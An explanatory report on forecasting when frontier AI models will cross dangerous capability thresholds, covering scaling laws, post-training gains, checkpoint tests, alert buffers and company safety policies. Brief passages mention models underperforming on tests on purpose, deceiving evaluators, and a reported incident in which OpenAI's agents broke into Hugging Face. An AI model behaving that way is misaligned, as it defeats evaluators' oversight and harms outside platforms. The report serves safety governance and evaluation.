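Many harmful tasks require a long chain of steps. In a cyberattack, for example, the attacker must find a weakness and then develop a way to exploit it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* concludes that Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, was a major advance in developing exploits. If that step was what had been stopping attackers, progress there alone could turn failed attacks into successful ones.

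Forecasting errors also grow when a task has many steps. If a task has ten independent steps and all of them must succeed, a model that completes each step 95 per cent of the time finishes the whole task 60 per cent of the time. A forecaster who predicts 90 per cent for each step will expect a success rate of 35 per cent, so an error of 5 points per step becomes an error of 25 points for the whole task. Agents can often notice a mistake and try again, so real errors may grow less than this.

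Direct tests of dangerous abilities are expensive, so forecasters have few past results to extrapolate from. Researchers can measure a model's contribution to harm by comparing people who have its help with people who don't. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that large studies of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models advance much faster. It proposes using studies of older models to forecast the results for new ones. It adds that the best predictors for biological risk may differ from those for cyberattacks, so one general benchmark may not predict both.

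Even a purely automated test can understate what a model can do if it limits the model to too few tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by the UK's AI Security Institute with the security company Irregular, reports that recent models succeed more often on cyber tasks when evaluators let them generate more tokens. A forecast fitted to scores from a test with a small token limit will therefore probably be too low. Most of these forecasts also describe the model before post-training, which adds another source of error.

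### Forecasting rare behaviours

Some dangerous behaviour is too rare to show up in tests. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes a model that is likely to comply with a harmful request for only one prompt in a hundred million. A developer might test millions of prompts without seeing this behaviour, but users may send billions and encounter it.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this kind of risk from a small test. For each prompt, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful response, even if it refuses almost every time. They found that the highest probability in a set of prompts grows predictably with the size of the set:

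−log(highest probability) = A / n^c,

where n is the number of prompts and A and c are constants fitted to the riskiest prompts in the test. OpenAI's forecast for HumanEval used the same form, with compute in place of the number of prompts.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest of 100 prompts produces a harmful response once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The base-10 logarithm of the number of attempts has fallen from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it falls by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the riskiest of 10,000 will produce a harmful response about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore reveal a serious risk even if it produced no harmful response.

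Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86 per cent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the prompt-set sizes they tried, 72 per cent were that close, and the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. The method relies on later prompts resembling those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

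*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* describes an attempt to train a model to be easier to forecast. In a simple password game, this training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training aimed only at reducing the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both methods need an existing model, so they can improve decisions about release but not decisions made before the model is trained.

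### Forecasts of agents compared with outcomes

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which predicted agents' benchmark scores for January 2026. They first compared six forecasting methods in a backtest on 38 models. The typical error (root mean square) was 8.2 points for the best method and 11.9 points for a direct forecast from compute. For the agent forecasts, they used a method with an error of 9.5 points because the data it needed were public. This method uses a model's release date to predict its rating in users' head-to-head votes, then uses that rating to predict its benchmark score.

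They made separate forecasts for agents with a simple set of tools and for the best publicly known agents. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, with the simple tools, but 62 per cent with the best public set-up.

The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, also asked 421 people to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and they tended to expect rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results. The table shows both sets of forecasts beside the outcomes.

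| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues, simple tools | Pimpale and colleagues, best agents | Survey median | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts = 1) | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | No forecast | No forecast | 60% | 72.6% |
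| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | No forecast | No forecast | 40% | 40.7% |

The survey's median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and about 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. Its largest error was on Cybench, the benchmark closest to measuring a dangerous ability, where it was 20 points too low. The statistical forecast for the best agents was also too low, by 16 points. Epoch AI suggests that some respondents didn't extend the existing trend, and that others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a test of hacking skill.

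Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they didn't account for new models that use more compute on each answer. Their best guess was that agents would match the human experts on RE-Bench in December 2026, with a 95 per cent range from August 2025 to May 2033. Agents did so by the end of 2025, though the reported score covers five of the seven tasks. This was within the range, but a range of nearly eight years is little help to a developer deciding when to start work on its security.

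Benchmarks also can't measure further gains in ability once models reach a perfect score. Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 35 of the Cybench challenges that Anthropic uses, according to *Cybench*, a web page that collects the company's results.

These forecasts were about the best score any company would reach by a certain date. A developer forecasting its own model may be more accurate because it knows the training plan.

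### Expert forecasts of biological risk

Experts have often underestimated progress on biological tests. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Most expected that AI would not match a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already matched such a team by April 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*.

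This error concerned an ability the experts considered dangerous. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent, and at 1.5 per cent if AI could match the virologists.

An earlier tournament showed the same tendency on general benchmarks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, experts gave a 21 to 44 per cent chance to the scores that models later reached on three tests, and superforecasters gave 7 to 20 per cent. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecaster gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from medium to high during 2025, which it did.

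However, better test scores don't always bring an equal gain in practical help. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* compares forecasts with the results of a mid-2025 randomised trial by the research group Active Site, which studied whether AI improved people's laboratory skills. Superforecasters predicted the results better than biosecurity and virology experts did. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of an outbreak, which suggests that the AI had helped less than they expected. A developer could therefore forecast a test score correctly and still misjudge the danger.

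### From forecast error to the chance of crossing

A single predicted score doesn't show how likely a model is to cross a threshold. Suppose that the threshold is a score of 60 and the developer predicts 50. The forecast has a standard error of 8 points, which describes the typical size of its errors and is close to the best result in Pimpale and colleagues' backtest. The threshold is then

(60 − 50) / 8 = 1.25

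standard errors above the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero, the chance of crossing is

1 − Φ(1.25) ≈ 0.11,

where Φ(1.25) is the share of the bell curve that lies below 1.25. The model has about an 11 per cent chance of crossing, even though the forecast is 10 points below the threshold. A developer that prepared only when its forecast exceeded 60 would be caught unprepared in about one in nine such cases.

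The answer depends heavily on the standard error:

| Standard error | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.6% |
| 8 points | 11% |
| 12 points | 20% |
| 16 points | 27% |

If the developer's forecasts are also usually 5 points too low, correcting for this raises the prediction from 50 to 55. With the same standard error of 8, the chance of crossing the threshold rises from 11 to 27 per cent.

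The Cybench result suggests that a standard error of 8 points may be too small for forecasts of dangerous abilities. The forecast for the best agents was 16 points too low, which is two standard errors. If 8 points were right, an underestimate at least that large would happen only about 2 per cent of the time. One error is weak evidence, but if the true standard error for such tests is nearer 16 points, the same forecast of 50 leaves a 27 per cent chance of crossing the threshold.

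## Capability added after pre-training

A developer can correctly forecast the capabilities of its pre-trained model and still be wrong about the system that its staff or customers use, because the forecast leaves out changes made after pre-training. Engineers train the model further, connect it to other software and let it use more computing power on each task. Any of these changes can push the model past a capability threshold.

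### From GPT-4o to o1

Some of the largest gains have come from reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The model attempts a problem many times, writing out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. A program checks the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The method suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check the result.

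Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 per cent and o1 scored 77 per cent. On the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics benchmark, they scored 50 per cent and 95 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that o1's extra training took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same compute for more pre-training would have made little difference. These estimates are guesses, because OpenAI has not published o1's compute or confirmed that o1 was built from GPT-4o. o1 also uses more compute on each answer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra training.

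Even so, a perfect prediction of GPT-4o's scores would have been 29 and 45 points too low for o1. A standard error of 8 points would not have covered either gap.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero model improved from 10 per cent to 71 per cent on a mathematics competition during reinforcement learning. This is a cleaner comparison because both scores come from one training run. Epoch AI puts the compute for the reinforcement learning stage at a fifth of the pre-training compute, while *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts it at 3.75 per cent.

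### New abilities or more reliable ones

Reinforcement learning may mostly make a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. If so, evaluators can look for those things in the pre-trained model by giving it many attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

A model with a 1 per cent chance of success per attempt will almost certainly fail a single-attempt test, but it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to early checkpoints and found that those with higher success rates over many attempts generally did better after this training.

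This test can miss capabilities that later training brings out. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and then tested it on a reasoning task called BoxNet. The share of problems it could solve within 1,024 attempts rose from 34 per cent to 51 per cent, so even 1,024 attempts with the original model would have missed some later successes. On many mathematics tests, that share fell, although the model did better on its first attempt. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied models trained to play chess. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mainly strengthened good moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it also brought out correct moves that had been very unlikely, and reinforced some wrong ones.

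*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) suggests testing the separate steps of a task as well as the whole. In experiments with three small models, some checkpoints could perform every step but never produced a complete solution. Reinforcement learning failed to improve these checkpoints until they had a modest amount of training on how to combine the steps, after which it worked well. A model that can carry out each stage of a cyberattack but never the whole attack may therefore be closer to a threshold than one would infer from its score of zero.

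Predicting exactly which problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (Duan, 2026) studied 18 post-training runs on two small models. Signals available before training, such as the original success rate, explained only 30 and 24 per cent of the variation that was predictable in principle. The gains of a single existing post-trained model from another family were a better predictor. This suggests that forecasts are more accurate after someone has tried similar training on another model.

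### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) studying whether the early part of a reinforcement learning run predicts the rest. They describe the score with an S-shaped curve:

score = R + (A − R) / (1 + (M/C)^B).

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R is the score before it begins, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. With invented values of R = 25 per cent, A = 65 per cent, M = 10,000 GPU-hours and B = 1, the score is 45 per cent after 10,000 GPU-hours, 58 per cent after 50,000 and 61 per cent after 100,000.

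In their largest test, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the result at 100,000. The test problems came from the same mathematics collection as the training problems, and they left agent tasks to future work. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 52 to 61 per cent, so a forecast made before that discovery would eventually have been 9 points too low.

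Cheng and colleagues compared this curve with a simpler law, in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted the first 200 steps of two training runs almost perfectly. When the researchers extended the runs to nearly twice the compute, the simpler law did better for the model trained only on mathematics, and the S-shaped curve did better for the one also trained on code. Predictions were reliable on mathematics tests but less so on coding and planning, which are closer to what a cyberattack requires.

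Both laws need results from a reinforcement learning run that is already under way. Shen and colleagues offer one that could work earlier. They trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, varied the compute for each stage, and fitted

score = f(loss) + g(N, D) × (log C − log C₀).

Here f(loss) is the score that a model with a given pre-training loss reaches after a reference amount of reinforcement learning, C₀. The second term adds points if the developer uses more reinforcement learning than C₀ and subtracts points if it uses less. The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, g, rises mainly with the number of pre-training tokens, D, and slightly with the number of parameters, N. Pre-training loss predicted the ranking of the models' later scores almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 in absolute value.

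A scaling law can predict the pre-training loss, so a developer could in principle forecast the score after reinforcement learning before starting to pre-train. A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics showed a similar pattern. Nobody has published a law that predicts the score after reinforcement learning for a leading model or for agent tasks.

Forecasting is also difficult here when small models score zero. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving each model a partial worked solution, measuring how its score rises with the size of the hint, and extrapolating to a larger model with no hint. Across one set of pre-trained models and four post-trained families, this cut the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. The method assumes that a developer trains every model in a family in the same way, so it can't anticipate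 a new kind of post-training.

### The upper boundary for a given pre-training budget

A forecaster who doesn't know which post-training methods will be used can look at how well the best methods have worked on similar models. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses scores from about 5,000 existing model versions and more than 2,000 that the researchers tested, covering 2022 to 2026. Many of these versions share a pre-trained base and differ only in their post-training. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve relating pre-training compute to the 98th percentile of scores, which only 2 per cent of models exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, that percentile was 83 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, and 54 per cent on the hardest MATH problems.

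To check how long the boundary lasts, the researchers divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the curve to each period and compared it with models from the next. Ideally, 98 per cent of the newer models would fall below the curve. On four of the six benchmarks, the actual share was within 2 percentage points of that, though a shortfall of 2 points still means that twice as many models as intended beat the boundary. The comparison also left out models with more compute than those in the earlier period. However, the boundary held for most tasks when the researchers tested it on additional models released up to March 2026.

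Mathematics was the main exception. Over the period studied, the estimated boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3 to 94 per cent on the hardest MATH problems. On MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, it rose from 15 to 52 per cent, and larger models kept their advantage.

Skill at cyberattacks may behave more like mathematics, since a program can check whether an attack worked and reward the model for it. In that case, a boundary fitted to last year's models would be too low. The researchers warn that a new type of recipe could raise the boundary without more pre-training compute.

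### Tools and computing at the time of use

A system can also become more capable with no further training. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, a product that connects Anthropic's models to programming tools. Better agent software had already nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. Outsiders can write such software too, so a developer doesn't know everything people will eventually connect to its model.

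Letting a model generate more tokens before it answers has a similar effect. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimated how far this can replace training. To reach 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed some 111,000 tokens, while models trained with about a tenth of that compute needed 1.6 million, or 14 times as many. (The article describes this gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25, but its own token counts give about 1.2.)

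The substitution has limits. In every period that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores stopped improving beyond some number of tokens, and models with more training compute scored higher at any token budget. But newer models have generally benefited from more tokens before their scores leveled off. An evaluator who reuses last year's token limit may therefore underestimate a newer model's capabilities.

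Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* points out that reinforcement learning can also allow models to do tasks they previously failed no matter how much compute they used on the answer.

### Whether the law should look beyond pre-training

These gains have led some to argue that rules based on pre-training focus on the wrong stage. According to Epoch AI, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 per cent of training compute when lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act. By 2025, it estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. A future model could stay far below a compute threshold and still have the abilities the threshold was meant to catch.

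Distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, widens the gap. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the compute, and most rules don't count the compute used to train the teacher. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that compute used to generate answers also undermines these rules. He describes a loop in which a model thinks at length to produce good training data, and a successor of similar size learns from it to give equally good answers more quickly. Ruiloba Portilla found that falling costs make such a loop easier to run, but could not tell whether companies are running one.

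Defenders of the present approach reply that later gains still depend on a large pre-training run. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training compute partly because the established scaling laws describe that stage. Newer evidence supports the view that the base model matters. Shen and colleagues got limited gains when they began reinforcement learning on weakly pre-trained models, and the best results of post-trained models still rise with pre-training compute. Distillation also requires a strong teacher model that has already been trained.

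This reply justifies using a large pre-training run as a signal that a developer should make a forecast, but not basing the forecast on pre-training alone. The 13-billion-parameter models that became so much better at mathematics show that later methods can greatly improve a base model without making it larger. A law that covers only large runs could also miss a company that distils someone else's model. Epoch AI would keep compute as a first filter and add capability tests or rules for whole companies and particular uses.

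### Forecasts that state their assumptions

A capability forecast is therefore useful in law only if it is conditional, meaning that it says what the developer expects to do after pre-training. It needs to state at least:

- the type and amount of post-training, including reinforcement learning and distillation;
- the tools and agent software that the model will have;
- the number of tokens and attempts allowed for each task.

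For example, a developer might predict a score of 50 on a cyberattack test for a model that receives 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning, has a web browser and can use a million tokens per task. If the developer later doubles the reinforcement learning or raises the token limit, the prediction no longer applies and the developer has to make a new one.

A developer that isn't sure of its plans can make a forecast for each possibility. Suppose again that the threshold is 60 and the standard error is 8 points, and take these invented plans:

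| What happens after pre-training | Chance of this happening | Predicted score | Chance of crossing if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and tools as planned | 60% | 50 | 11% |
| More reinforcement learning and better tools | 30% | 58 | 40% |
| A new method with a gain as large as o1's on GPQA Diamond | 10% | 79 | 99% |

The overall chance of crossing is

0.6 × 0.11 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.28.

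The forecast for the planned training alone is 11 per cent, less than half of the total risk. The 10 per cent estimate for a new method is the hardest to justify, yet it accounts for about a third of the total.

The EU's Code of Practice already requires companies that follow it to repeat their risk assessment before a significant update to an existing model, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A new forecast for weight security has to come earlier, before the extra training.

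## Testing a model while it is still being trained

A developer can test checkpoints during the training run, so it doesn't have to rely only on the forecast it made before training. It can use each result as the starting point for a new forecast that covers only the next stretch of training.

Forecasts of a model's capabilities tend to be more accurate when they extrapolate over less compute. A forecast from a proxy run with 1 per cent of the planned compute extrapolates by a factor of 100. A forecast from a checkpoint a quarter of the way through pre-training extrapolates by a factor of four, and one from a halfway checkpoint by a factor of two. But later forecasts leave less time to act. In a four-month run at constant speed, three months remain after the quarter-way checkpoint and two after the halfway one. Developers therefore still need the early forecast for safeguards that take longer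 to build, but checkpoint tests can show that it was too low while the developer can still slow down or stop training.

### The testing cycle

Thorough tests for dangerous abilities are too slow to repeat every week. Developers therefore run quick automated tests at chosen trigger points and run a full assessment if the results come too close to a threshold.

The EU Code of Practice, a voluntary code that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, uses this approach. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text. Under Measure 1.2, companies run "lighter-touch" tests throughout a model's life, and broaden or deepen the assessment depending on the results. These tests don't have to meet the Code's standards for full evaluations. The Code names several kinds of trigger point but lets each company set its own, as long as the company describes and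 justifies them. The examples in this table are invented:

| Trigger point | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Every four weeks | A sudden gain between two tests |
| Training compute | Each doubling of compute | Post-training gains that need little compute |
| Development stage | The end of pre-training and of each post-training run | Growth during a long stage |
| User access | Before employees can use the model | Abilities a thief could steal during training |
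| Compute per answer, or tools | When the token limit rises tenfold or the model gets a web browser | Gains from further training |

Compute triggers often use effective compute, which also counts improvements in algorithms. Using three times the compute with algorithms three times as efficient gives nine times the effective compute. A common interval between tests is a fourfold increase in effective compute, which works better between models than within a single run. In a four-month run at constant speed, fourfold steps fall after about two days, one week, one month and four months. Unless the developer also had a time trigger, it would run no tests between the first month and the end of the run, when the model is most capable.

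A large company may have many training runs under way and must decide which to test. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes how the Forum's members decide. Some exempt runs below a certain amount of compute, unless the model is specialised, for example in biological sequences. They look more closely at planned major launches and at runs that use new methods to get more capability from the same compute.

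During training, the developer can track "leading indicators" such as loss or benchmark scores and compare them with earlier models. Nobody can yet reliably translate a benchmark gain into real-world ability, so the warning sign is a large departure from the pattern in those models. An unexpectedly low score also deserves attention, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

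If the indicators jump, the developer moves to slower tests. Comparing the model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing whether it has a skill that experts consider a bottleneck, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work, takes a few days to a couple of weeks for a model near a threshold. Evaluators can also simulate much of an attack, with and without the model's help. This gives the most direct evidence, but the Frontier Model Forum warns that it may cost too much to do for every model. If the tests confirm a dangerous ability, the developer can strengthen security for the rest of training or restrict access.

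The Forum would allow developers to wait until closer to release to test for misuse by people with few resources, who usually need a widely released model to cause serious harm. It sees a stronger case for early tests of a model's ability to act autonomously, deceive its evaluators or help sophisticated attackers, who might steal the weights during training. It also acknowledges that testing models during training raises technical problems that need more research.

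### Why checkpoints understate the finished model

A pre-training checkpoint has had no post-training, so a low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or only that nobody has elicited it yet. Both possibilities matter for weight security, because someone who stole the weights could do the post-training themselves.

One way to correct for a checkpoint's low score is to give a copy of it some post-training before the test. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for company policies, calls for evaluators to try what a malicious person with the weights might try. They would fine-tune the model, even on harmful tasks, and give it the best available prompts, tools and agent software. A developer is unlikely to repeat full post-training for every checkpoint, and a shortened version will probably still give too low a score.

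Even the simpler steps are easy to miss. According to Anthropic's public record of its policy's first year, some tests left out basic techniques, including letting the model reason in writing before answering and taking the best of several attempts (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought it unlikely that it had underestimated its models' capabilities by much.

A developer can also estimate the released model's score by adding the gain it expects from post-training to the checkpoint's score. If its previous model rose from 30 to 50 points between the end of pre-training and release, it might add 20 points. This works only while the post-training methods stay similar, and an estimate based on GPT-4o's gain would have been far too low for o1.

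### Precursory capabilities

Testing for the simpler skills that a dangerous ability depends on can also give an early signal. Apollo Research's *Precursory Capabilities* (2025) defines these precursors as components a model needs to perform the dangerous action. Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, arranges them on a scale from basic skills to the dangerous ability itself. A hypothetical scale for cyberattacks might run from understanding code to finding a known flaw, finding a new one, writing a program to exploit it and carrying out a complete attack. Each step could trigger a further test or safeguard. Apollo also wants developers to tell government AI institutes about a precursor as soon as they find it, before they release the model.

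If a dangerous ability requires a skill, a model without that skill can't have the ability. A model with the skill may still lack other skills the ability requires, so a positive result is only a warning. METR's template uses the same logic. Evaluators look for tasks that the model can't do despite serious effort, but that any model with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do.

The weak point is the claim that a skill is necessary. An attacker might supply the missing skill personally or, as the Frontier Model Forum notes, combine two models with opposite strengths. Precursors can also cause false alarms, as the internal component in Howe's experiments did.

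Apollo bases its case on how abilities depend on one another and does not measure how long a model takes to get from one step to the next. A developer needs that measurement to know how urgent a warning is.

### Forecasting the compute left before a threshold

Developers can measure how far a model is from a capability threshold by how much more training compute it would need to pass it. Under METR's template, they should forecast this for each threshold by fitting scaling laws to their test results.

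The direct law from the Apple study can illustrate the calculation. In the earlier invented example, ten times the compute raised a model's score from 61 to about 73 per cent. If the threshold is 73 per cent, the model would reach it after a tenfold increase in compute. A fourfold increase would bring the score to about 69 per cent, still below the threshold. A second fourfold increase would cross it, because the model would then need only 2.5 times more compute to reach it.

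Under the template, the developer has to write a safety case before it trains its leading model further or builds a larger one. The safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next increase in training or size won't cross a threshold without the necessary safeguards. A third party must approve it. The developer repeats the full tests whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months to catch gains from post-training. If it can't confirm within four weeks of starting the tests that its security matches the model's abilities, it stops developing more capable models until it can.

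METR wrote the template mainly for companies that trail the leading AI developers, and warns that its rules for more advanced models may be inadequate for the leaders.

### Calculating the safety buffer

The alert level must be below the threshold, and the distance between them is the safety buffer. The buffer has to cover the growth in the model's capabilities between tests and during the next test.

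Suppose that a model scores just below the alert level, so the developer takes no action. The next test begins g months after the first one began and takes t months. By the time the developer has the new result, the model has been improving for g + t months. If its ability doubles every d months, it has grown by a factor of 2^((g + t)/d). To get the result before the crossing, the developer needs

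alert level = threshold × 2^(−(g + t)/d).

The formula needs a measure of ability that can meaningfully double. METR uses task length, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time, and estimates that it doubles every 3.6 months. If tests begin every ten weeks and take three weeks, the total gap is 13 weeks, or three months:

2^(−3/3.6) ≈ 0.56.

The alert level should therefore be about 56 per cent of the threshold, or about 22 hours for a threshold of 40-hour tasks. The next table shows how this level depends on the gap and the speed of progress.

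| Total gap, including the test | Alert level if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Alert level if ability doubles every 7.2 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 82% | 91% |
| 3 months | 56% | 75% |
| 6 months | 31% | 56% |

METR's rate describes progress across successive models rather than within one training run. A new model starts with no ability and may overtake its predecessors within months, so its ability can double much faster. Progress in pre-training may then slow, because each month adds less compute relative to what has already been used. At constant speed, the second month doubles the compute used so far, while the fourth adds only a third. Post-training can speed up progress again.

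A developer testing a model during a training run should estimate the doubling time for task length from that run's own checkpoints. If task length doubled in the past month and keeps doubling monthly, the alert would be set at 12.5 per cent of the threshold for a three-month gap between tests, and at about 62 per cent for a three-week gap.

The formula is also accurate only if the test measures everything the model can do. If post-training would multiply a checkpoint's task length by 1.5, the alert level for the checkpoint before post-training falls from 56 to 37 per cent of the threshold. A margin for measurement error would lower it further.

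A developer can reduce the buffer it needs by pausing training during each test, so that the model doesn't improve while evaluators work. At Heim and Koessler's rental prices, a two-week pause in a four-month run of 10^26 operations would waste about $8 million of chip time if the company had no other use for the chips.

With this calculation, the developer gets a warning before the model crosses the threshold, but no time to build a safeguard. If a safeguard is not ready, the developer has to add its lead time to the gap. With the nine-month lead time from the first section's example, the total becomes 12 months and the alert level falls to about 10 per cent of the threshold.

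An alert set as low as 10 per cent would cause many false alarms. With an alert at 56 per cent, any model that finishes between that level and the threshold goes through a full assessment, which finds that it has not crossed the threshold. An alert at 10 per cent would also trigger full assessments of far weaker models.

### Current test intervals and buffers

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of twelve company policies covered how often to test. Three leading developers set out their current rules in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* and earlier documents.

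| Developer | When it must assess or review a model | How it allows for a late or uncertain result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Risk reports every three to six months, with extra analyses for some more dangerous models | Judgement about the remaining distance, with no fixed buffer |
| Google DeepMind | Before a new leading model's first outside release, with checks for new abilities after post-training runs | Alert thresholds that it can adjust to the rate of progress |
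| OpenAI | Before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release | Stricter safeguards when early evidence suggests a crossing |

Anthropic's original policy had the most precise rule. It required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute or every three months, with a sixfold buffer in effective compute. The difference between fourfold and sixfold left a factor of 1.5 for growth during the test and for errors. In October 2024 the company extended the three-month interval to six months and dropped the sixfold buffer.

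Anthropic had found the rule hard to follow. It completed one round of tests three days late because it was improving how it drew out the model's abilities, and its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the buffer. The delay was trivial. Anthropic said the more serious problem was that the three-month deadline pushed teams to test more often but less thoroughly. It also concluded that the science was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

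However, longer intervals between tests require a larger buffer. At METR's estimated rate of progress, extending the interval from three to six months lowers the correct alert level from 56 to 31 per cent of the threshold. Anthropic replaced its fixed buffer with a requirement to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, which leaves more to judgement.

Anthropic's current deadlines are mostly for publishing analyses. It must publish one when it releases a significantly more capable model, and another within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage by AI or of automated research. The 30 days start when Anthropic reaches that conclusion, so the deadline doesn't limit how long it can take to notice the greater risk. The rule for internal models also doesn't cover help with biological weapons, although someone who stole a model could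 use it for that before its release.

Like the formula above, Google DeepMind's alert thresholds are meant to flag that a model may reach a dangerous level before the next full assessment. The company sets no fixed testing interval, but it may test more often or change the alerts if progress is too fast for the existing buffer. In April 2026, it added lower "tracked" levels for some risks, including biological weapons but not cyberattacks.

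If an alert turns out to be false, Google DeepMind may reset it. This avoids repeated investigations of harmless models, but raising the alert too far would eliminate the buffer between it and the dangerous level. The company also says it may wait until a model reaches the dangerous level to choose specific safeguards. If a safeguard takes a long time to prepare, waiting until then would waste the early warning.

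OpenAI's experience is the clearest example of the burden an alert can impose. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model at the company's "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that Astra, then an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company acted on this preliminary evidence and extended its monitoring to all use of Astra with tools.

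That summer OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other Astra training and testing jobs had to wait until engineers moved them to more secure systems. Monitoring used about 20 per cent as much compute as the model activity it covered. These delays and the extra compute were only partly due to the Astra alert, because OpenAI was also responding to a July incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

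In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any leading reinforcement learning run. Like METR's template, this would make the developer justify the next stage of training before it begins.

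## How long safeguards take, and how fast capability grows

A warning during training is useful only if the developer can finish its safeguards before the model crosses the capability threshold. Safeguards can take anywhere from days to years to prepare. On METR's main measure, the ability of leading models doubles in less than four months.

### Weight security

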